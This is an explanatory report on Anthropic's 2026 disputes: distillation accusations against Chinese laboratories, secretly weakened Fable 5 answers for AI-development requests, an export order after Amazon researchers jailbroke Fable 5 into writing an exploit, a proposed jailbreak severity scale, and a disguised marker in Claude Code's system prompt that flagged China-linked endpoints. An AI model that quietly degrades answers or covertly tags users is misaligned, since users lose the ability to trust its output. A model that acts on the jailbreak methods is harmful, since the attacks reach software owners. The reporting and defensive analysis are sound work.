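An account averaging 26 requests a day would not look suspicious, since a programmer using Claude Code can exceed that number in one job. The low average fits Anthropic's description of operators who spread their requests thinly to avoid detection, and it helps explain why the company looks for coordination across accounts. It is equally consistent with an innocent explanation, in which 25,000 programmers, some of them at Alibaba, bought ordinary access through a reseller.

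Actual use may also have differed greatly from the average. If Anthropic kept banning accounts and each lasted only nine days, about 5,000 would have been active at any one time, each making 128 exchanges a day. Or a few busy accounts could have made most of the exchanges while thousands of others were nearly idle. Telling distillation from heavy programming would require knowing how repetitive the prompts were and how the requests were spread over accounts and hours. Those data still would not show whether Alibaba trained a model on the answers or whether its management had approved the operation.

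If the accusation is right, Anthropic's earlier measures did not deter Alibaba. The campaign began two months after the February post and continued for six weeks after the White House memorandum.

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, urged Congress to respond with export controls on advanced American computing power. The existing controls offered little help against distillation. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce who had run export administration, as saying, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." Limits on computing power would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train on Claude's answers but would not stop them from collecting those answers.

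### Countermeasures and the limits on Fable 5

In February Anthropic described several defences. It had built classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort requests into categories, to recognise patterns typical of distillation, including attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning. Other tools looked for coordinated behaviour across many accounts. The company was passing technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It had also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters exploited most often.

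Anthropic was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because clear, complete answers serve both purposes. For example, a company could shorten or hide the reasoning behind an answer, but some customers rely on that reasoning to check the result.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with new limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and work on frontier AI development. When one of the first three detected a request in its area in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. The API blocked such requests by default and returned a reason.

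The fallback to Opus 4.8 protected only Fable 5's improvements over that model from distillation, since a laboratory could still collect Opus 4.8's answers. The classifier also had to judge prompts that can look ordinary individually, though a request to reconstruct hidden reasoning is easier to recognise as distillation than a request for working code.

Anthropic handled frontier AI development differently, and this caused the trouble. When a user asked for help with building systems to train large models, or with designing AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. The original passage, which the newsletter writer thezvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed methods that included modifying the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a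 chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share would have been far higher for an engineer who built training systems.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, described the restrictions as an attempt to keep China's AI laboratories out of Anthropic's most powerful public model. That is a reasonable reading of the distillation classifier, given the February accusations. The limits on AI development had a broader purpose. Anthropic wrote that it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, and it named no country. It also wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", which fits the accused laboratories but would also fit an American company willing to break the terms.

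The protest came from Western researchers, who were also the customers most likely to encounter the limits while using the model openly. A Chinese laboratory using Fable 5 under a false name could hardly complain. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who had led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, argued that the limits would also hurt people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

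Others objected that the policy served Anthropic's own interests. Jeremy Howard, of the non-profit research group Fast AI, said Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

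Secrecy was the hardest part to defend. A researcher whose request is refused can use another model or do the work by hand, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it or wrongly conclude from it that an idea does not work. Users would not see the classifier's mistakes either, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% estimate.

Anthropic backed down within two days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to make robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower and would catch fewer innocent requests. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

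Anthropic kept the restriction on help with frontier AI development but stopped concealing it. From then on, users would see when a flagged request of this kind went to Opus 4.8, as they did with other flagged requests. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

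### Replies from China and the charge of hypocrisy

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the June letter. China's Ministry of Commerce commented later in the summer, after Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 in July and American accusations followed. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The two claims are compatible, since a company can distil its own models, but how widespread distillation is would matter little if it were beyond doubt that Chinese companies had not distilled American models.

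Fudan University's essay, published in May, gave a fuller reply. It accused the Americans of a double standard, arguing that nobody had called it a threat to national security when Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. These are fair examples of how common the practice is, but both were small academic projects that openly named their sources. That makes them a weak precedent for a commercial campaign through thousands of false accounts.

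The essay also cited Cursor, the American code editor, as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model. Cursor's maker launched a model called Composer 2 in March. After developers noticed a reference to Kimi in its technical identifiers, the company admitted that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published that model's parameters for others to use, and Cursor trained them further, which is not distillation. Cursor can be criticised for failing to give credit at first, but it did not have to get past any restriction to obtain the model.

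A more damaging comparison concerns Anthropic's own training data. Authors sued the company for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books to train its models. In June 2025, a California court indicated that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but it let the claims about pirated copies proceed. That September, Anthropic agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement. When Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI business, asked, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Lichtenberg (2026) linked the accusations to a long-running argument about the line between fraud and normal practice in the industry.

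The comparison weakens the case for calling the copying theft, although it does not make the accusations false. Anthropic built Claude partly from the work of people who had not agreed to it, and now objects when others build on Claude without its agreement. It is also unclear whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property rights, because no court has set a clear precedent.

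In its February post, Anthropic made a narrower complaint, which the comparison weakens less. It accepted that distillation is generally legitimate but objected that the laboratories had used false accounts, evaded the regional ban and broken terms that forbid training competing models. An author whose book Anthropic took from a pirate library may not be persuaded by this distinction, but breaking a contract and lying about one's identity are wrong whatever the other party has done elsewhere.

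### Doubts about the evidence

Nearly all public information about these campaigns comes from the companies that say they were the victims. Just Security's article made this point even though its author favours sanctions against the laboratories. It added that the public record does not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory's work.

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post described the evidence but included no account records or network addresses, and its one sample prompt was an approximation. There are good reasons to withhold such details, which would help the laboratories avoid detection and could expose innocent customers. But an outsider has to trust Anthropic's judgement about who was behind the traffic and what it was for.

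That judgement is probably more reliable about who used Claude than about why. Tracing accounts to named researchers is strong evidence that DeepSeek's staff used Claude. But laboratories also send large batches of repetitive prompts to each other's models to compare them with their own, and 150,000 exchanges would not be unusual for that. The requests to reconstruct reasoning and to write censorship-safe replies are harder to explain as testing. For MiniMax and Moonshot, the volume of exchanges makes testing less likely, though ordinary programming by their staff could account for some of it.

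In February OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil models from OpenAI and other American laboratories, including by new methods of concealment. This gave Anthropic's claims some independent support, because OpenAI was describing its own systems, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. The White House memorandum referred to information held by the government but did not make clear how much of it had come from the companies.

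Anthropic also had money at stake. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before it wrote to the senators, and tighter controls on Chinese competitors would help its business. But the accusation was also a commercial risk, because investors could conclude that a competitor could copy some of Claude's abilities cheaply. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told Osmonbekov that the affair could make Anthropic look strategically important or make its future profits look insecure, and he expected the worry about profits to weigh more.

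## June and July 2026: the US export order and Anthropic's offer of closer cooperation

Anthropic's letter accusing Alibaba of copying Claude was dated 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. It made Fable 5 public again on 1 July, after adding a safeguard and promising the government closer cooperation.

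### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, along with limits on AI research that Anthropic soon had to make visible. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

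Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud, then found a way past the safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, they essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it.

It is not clear how the finding led to an order. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

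Officials and Anthropic also gave different accounts of the hours before the order. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the exchange had destroyed trust. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said the government had offered only verbal evidence. The two sides were already on bad terms because of their dispute over military uses of Claude.

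The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It required a licence for any export of the two models and for any transfer to a foreign national, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

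Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. Its regional rules concern location and ownership, but the order depended on citizenship and immigration status, so it covered, for example, a French engineer on a work visa in Seattle, whom Anthropic's rules had never excluded. Nationality was even harder to check for requests through the API, because a company's sales software may call Claude on behalf of hundreds of employees, and Anthropic sees the company's account but not the employees' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that they might have to find every internal tool that could pass a foreign colleague's request to the models.

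Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The company obeyed the order but publicly objected to it the same day. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

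### The fear of Chinese military use

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Reuters saw a copy of his letter, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The fear was plausible. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If operators linked to Alibaba could use Claude through thousands of false accounts, as Anthropic had just alleged, an intelligence service presumably could too. The White House knew of the allegation, but no public evidence shows that the allegation influenced the order.

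The scope of the order is harder to defend. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, pointed out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The restriction also covered Canadians and Germans as well as Chinese and Russians. The best argument for such breadth is probably that an order confined to China would have achieved little, because it would have repeated a ban that Anthropic was already failing to enforce. The worldwide order reached the users in China who had got around that ban, but it also shut out every legitimate customer.

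### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, under the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that law, lets Kessler's bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

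Both powers concern exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude, because the model stays on a server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

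For foreigners inside the United States, the legal question is whether Anthropic "releases" controlled technology to them. Harvard Law Review argued that it probably does not, because a user never sees the model's parameters, design or source code. Commerce could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, and Anthropic's accusations against Chinese laboratories would support that answer. But in a similar case, the regulations do not count giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

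The order had a stronger basis when applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the model's parameters, because giving them that access probably counts as a release.

Mayer Brown thought the government's concern about military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it knew of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person.

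On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the office of Representative Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technology. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

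Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that Commerce had not put the order through an interagency review, and that "is informed" letters do not need one. His answer covered only one of the two powers that Lutnick had invoked. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. The order had ended by then, which removed most of the pressure for a court to decide whether access to a model is an export.

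### What Amazon's method could do

Anthropic and its partners spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the single exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

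The Kimi result matters most for the government's stated fear, because a Chinese military hacker could have got the results in Amazon's report from a Chinese model, without a false account or a reseller. Gizmodo wrote that the result also supported many cybersecurity experts' claim that the order helped the Chinese AI industry more than anyone else. They may be right, but few customers can have switched to Chinese models solely because of an 18-day absence, with Opus 4.8 still on sale.

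Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Kessler had named as the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick issued the order.

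The tests show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but an official might still have worried that the same method would work on harder flaws that only a model of Fable 5's strength could find. Anthropic answered that the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had involved only routine defensive work.

"Routine" is a generous word for the exploit. When Anthropic published its rules for Fable 5 in July, it put requests into four groups:

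- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits;
- low-risk work of the same mixed kind, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find;
- benign work, such as debugging.

Fable 5 is supposed to block the first two groups and a large part of the third. Blocking so much of the third creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin, so a request that slips past the safeguards is more likely to be harmless. Finding the flaws in Amazon's report falls in the third group, but writing the exploit appears to fall in the second. The exploit was trivial enough for a much weaker model to write, but Fable 5's safeguards were still meant to prevent it from doing so.

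Anthropic responded by training another classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that when its writer used Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, the safeguards switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

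### How the order ended

Mythos 5, the less restricted product, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from its licence requirement. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce was now judging organisations rather than nationalities, which made the rule much easier to apply. Lutnick's second letter did not cover Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also discussing with the government how to handle such cases in future.

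OpenAI announced the same day that its next models would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step.

Lutnick withdrew the order on the evening of 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane noted that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. He addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei.

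### Four commitments to the government

Anthropic published its own, longer list that day. It had already spent nearly two years on testing with the government, and ten weeks in talks while officials drafted an executive order on AI. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. It expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing.

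Anthropic will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The agencies will also be able to try to break the models' safeguards before the public can, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them. This commitment responds most directly to what went wrong in June, although the government had already tested Fable 5 before its release. Early testing would not have prevented the dispute unless the two sides had also agreed on which findings should delay a launch.

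**Fast sharing of threat information.** When Anthropic finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the government and hand over its new safeguards for independent testing. It will show agencies its threat reports before publishing them and join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the June executive order. Anthropic had been passing technical indicators of distillation to the authorities since at least February. It probably counts large distillation campaigns as misuse. If so, this commitment will give the government regular information about what Chinese laboratories do on Claude.

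**Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government and will provide "a significant compute allocation" for government tests and research. It did not say how many staff or how much computing power it would commit.

Anthropic said it would work with the government and competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and would contribute tests and tools. It added that such rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all leading developers.

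These promises go further than the three conditions in Lutnick's letter, as press reports and lawyers have described them. For instance, the letter did not require Anthropic to donate computing power. But the terms Anthropic agreed with Commerce were still secret in mid-July, according to Spencer Fane, so it is impossible to tell how many of the promises were voluntary.

### The jailbreak severity scale

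Anthropic also proposed an industry-wide scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. No agreed scale existed, so a minor jailbreak could cause as much alarm as a disastrous one. Anthropic began drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. It based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

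The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get the level.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A score of 0 ends the assessment at CJS-0.
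- **Breadth** is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

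Suppose somebody discovers a paragraph of text that, when pasted in front of a request, makes a model write working attacks on unknown flaws in browsers, databases and routers, which no other tool can do. Capability gain is 4 because the attacks would help even an expert. Breadth gets the top score because the paragraph works on many kinds of target. Ease of weaponisation also gets the top score because the paragraph works first time for anyone who can paste text. If the discoverer has posted it on a public forum, discoverability gets the top score too, and the jailbreak is a CJS-4.

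If the discoverer had told only the developer, discoverability would be 0 and the total would be lower. The developer could still rate the jailbreak as critical, because the total sets only a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level if, for example, the model has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon.

If a Chinese laboratory released an open-weight model six months later that wrote the same attacks for anyone who asked, capability gain would fall to 0 and the jailbreak would become a CJS-0. The paragraph would still work as well as before, and the attacks would do as much damage. Anthropic made the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects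 Log4Shell.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, since blocking one achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It also builds Anthropic's side of the June argument into the scale. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline added little or no capability and would probably have been rated CJS-0. A government that disagreed would have to argue that Kimi K2.7 and the other baseline models were not equivalent. As freely available models improve, many jailbreaks will drop down the scale even if no one fixes them.

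*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a database attack that any beginner's tutorial explains is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic promised to begin temporary countermeasures at once for the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers could submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

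Resilient Cyber welcomed the scale but had two main objections. First, it rates the jailbreak technique and leaves out the setting. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a shop's customer service chatbot but an emergency in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using its scores to set federal deadlines for fixing flaws. Second, companies would own the scale on which others judge their products. Resilient Cyber's writer preferred to merge it with a broader system that OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security standards, is developing. The writer, a founding member of that project, admitted the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have people among the project's founders, so it is a little odd that they started a separate scale.

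### Settlement, concession or advantage

Both sides presented the outcome as cooperation. Anthropic called it "a constructive resolution", and Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's history partly supports this account, since the company had worked with government testers for years and had asked for legal rules on unsafe releases before it had anything to gain by doing so. Gizmodo found Anthropic's announcement more conciliatory than defensive, although the company plainly thought it had done nothing to deserve the order.

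Lutnick's word "approve" is awkward, however, because the executive order of 2 June does not require developers to get approval. Anthropic negotiated while its best product was switched off, as it prepared for a stock market listing and faced possible criminal penalties. Lutnick can reimpose the export order whenever he decides that Anthropic has broken its promises. Kessler told the House committee that other companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce", and Spencer Fane called it a ceasefire.

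A more suspicious reading is that the arrangement suits large companies. Anthropic can afford to give officials computing power, lend engineers for government tests and staff a jailbreak desk all night, but a start-up with forty employees can't. If these promises become a standard that every developer has to meet, the companies that wrote it will have an advantage. The scale also suits developers who keep their models on their own servers. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks, but a laboratory that publishes a model's parameters can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded.

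This has some merit, but it is a weak account of Anthropic's motives. The order hurt one of the largest companies in the industry, and OpenAI had to delay a general release at the same time. The early access commitment applies only to models that advance the frontier, which few small companies build. Anthropic also invited other developers to join the work on the scale. The more immediate unfairness is that Anthropic now has an understanding with Commerce, however shaky, while other developers have to guess what would provoke an order against them.

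Of the three readings, pressure explains the timing best. Anthropic might well have made most of these offers without it, and had already made some of them. But without pressure, it would hardly have made Fable 5 more irritating for programmers in order to block a technique it considered harmless.

Neither the four commitments nor the jailbreak scale mentions China, and Chinese laboratories are not party to either. Under the scale, a model like Kimi K2.7 can only be counted as part of the baseline.

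### What had come of the offer by December

In late November 2026, almost five months after publishing the scale, Anthropic still described it as an early draft that it was improving with partners. By September, in the technical document for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, Anthropic had reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is the scale's name for CJS-4, though the company may have been using the word in its ordinary sense. Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin because it was better at hacking, but Anthropic said that it raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

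Anthropic's commitments to government are harder to track because it attached no dates or amounts to them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has provided the promised computing power or how early officials now see its models. The promise of a common voluntary standard has made the most public progress, because the White House took it up in the accord it signed with AI companies in September.

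## June and July 2026: the discovery of a hidden marker in Claude Code

On 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its order on Fable 5, two developers reported that Claude Code was secretly marking some of the requests it sent. When a user's settings suggested a link to China, the program changed the punctuation in a line about the date. It had been doing this for about three months. An Anthropic engineer confirmed the finding that night and promised to remove the code.

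### Who found it

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 found the marker more or less by accident. According to King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site, the user noticed that version 2.1.196 of Claude Code switched off a feature called Remote Control for people connecting through a proxy (a server that relays their traffic), then took the program apart and found the marking code.

The other developer was looking for privacy problems. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo (2026) published the relevant code from a copy of the same version. Anthropic had digitally signed that copy on 29 June, which is good evidence that the code was Anthropic's and nobody had tampered with it.

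The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits LegitMichel777 with the first report, while *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) credits Thereallo. Both reports date from 30 June, and others soon repeated the work.

*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared successive releases and found that the marking began in version 2.1.91, which The Decoder dates to 2 April. Version 2.1.90 inserted the date directly, while 2.1.91 passed it through a new function. Schmalbach found the same function in 2.1.92 and 2.1.196. According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, the security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. These checks cover only five of the affected versions, but they include the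 first and last, so the code was probably there throughout.

### How the marker worked

Claude Code sends a block of instructions and background information along with whatever the user types. Programmers call this block the system prompt, and users normally never see it. It includes the date, because a model has no clock of its own. From version 2.1.91, the program prepared the date line in five steps:

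1. It checked whether the user had set a custom endpoint, an address other than Anthropic's own to which Claude Code should send its requests. If not, it wrote the ordinary date line and skipped the remaining steps.
2. It compared the custom address with a list of 147 domains.
3. It searched the address for any of 11 keywords associated with Chinese AI laboratories.
4. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China.
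5. It wrote the date line, using the punctuation to record the three results.

The first entry on the domain list was "cn", which matched every address in China's national domain. Other entries belonged to Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and other large Chinese companies. Many more appeared to belong to resellers or relay services, some with names like "openclaude" and "claude-opus". The keywords included "deepseek", "moonshot", "minimax" and "zhipu", as well as "xaminim", which is "minimax" backwards.

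Anthropic had disguised both lists so that a simple text search of the program would not find them. Computers store each letter as a number, and the disguise combined each number with 91 using an operation called XOR. This turns "c" (99) and "n" (110) into 56 and 53, the numbers for the characters "8" and "5". A second step, Base64, rewrote the result in a standard alphabet, so that "cn" by itself would become "ODU=". Schmalbach said the disguise was "not serious encryption". Anyone with a copy of the program could reverse both steps, because the code also contained the number 91.

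The apostrophe in "Today's" recorded the results for the custom address. It could be any of four characters that look almost the same on screen but that a computer stores differently.

| Apostrophe | Unicode name | Address matched the domain list | Address contained a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| ' | Apostrophe (U+0027) | No | No |
| ’ | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) | Yes | No |
| ʼ | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | No | Yes |
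| ʹ | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | Yes | Yes |

Thereallo's code and Schmalbach's reproduction both give these meanings. King of Computer Media's *Claude Code exposed for having built-in hidden detection code* (2026) gives a different table, with only three forms and a character that is not in the published code.

The date itself recorded the time zone. It had hyphens for most of the world and slashes for the two Chinese settings. Three invented users show how the parts combined:

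| User | Connection | Date line |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, a programmer in Chengdu | Straight to Anthropic | Today's date is 2026-06-30. |
| Zhao, a programmer in Shanghai | Through a reseller on the domain list | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| Anna, in the Shanghai office of a German engineering firm | Through the firm's own server in Germany, which is not on the list | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |

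Lin's line is the ordinary one, even though Lin is in China, because the program stopped at the first step. Zhao's line has a changed apostrophe and slashes, while Anna's has only the slashes.

### What Anthropic could learn from it

The apostrophe had four forms and the date had two, so the line had eight possible states, or three bits of information. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an analysis by the security company Penligent, pointed out that these figures describe only what the program could send. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its servers read the marker or stored the result.

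One of the eight states was the ordinary date line. An engineer in Chicago connecting through an unlisted company server produced the same line as someone connecting directly, so the marker did not reveal every custom endpoint. It also showed only categories, so Anthropic could learn that Zhao's address was on the list, but not which of the 147 entries it matched.

The categories were also untidy. Moonshot's main domain was on the domain list and contained a keyword, so it produced the prime. DeepSeek's API address matched only a keyword, so it produced the modifier apostrophe. The two laboratories produced different marks only because of how somebody at Anthropic had compiled the lists. The right single quotation mark did not necessarily indicate a Chinese company, because it also covered resellers whose addresses had no visible connection with China.

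The program ignored people in China who connected directly. It did not look up the user's IP address or check for a VPN, a service that routes a user's traffic through another location. These omissions would make sense if the program was aimed at resellers rather than Chinese users in general. Anthropic can see the IP address of a direct connection, but when a reseller relays the request, Anthropic sees the reseller's server instead. The marker restored a little of the missing information.

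It could do so only if the relay passed the date line on to Claude. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic and made no claim about how often that happened. Sometimes Anthropic would have received nothing. For example, a customer who pointed Claude Code at Zhipu's Claude-compatible server to use a Zhipu model would have sent the marker to Zhipu, one of the companies Anthropic was trying to detect.

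A keyword mark on a request that reached Anthropic meant that a server with a Chinese laboratory's name in its address was passing requests to Claude. That would not prove distillation, but it would have given Anthropic a good reason to look at the account.

### False alarms

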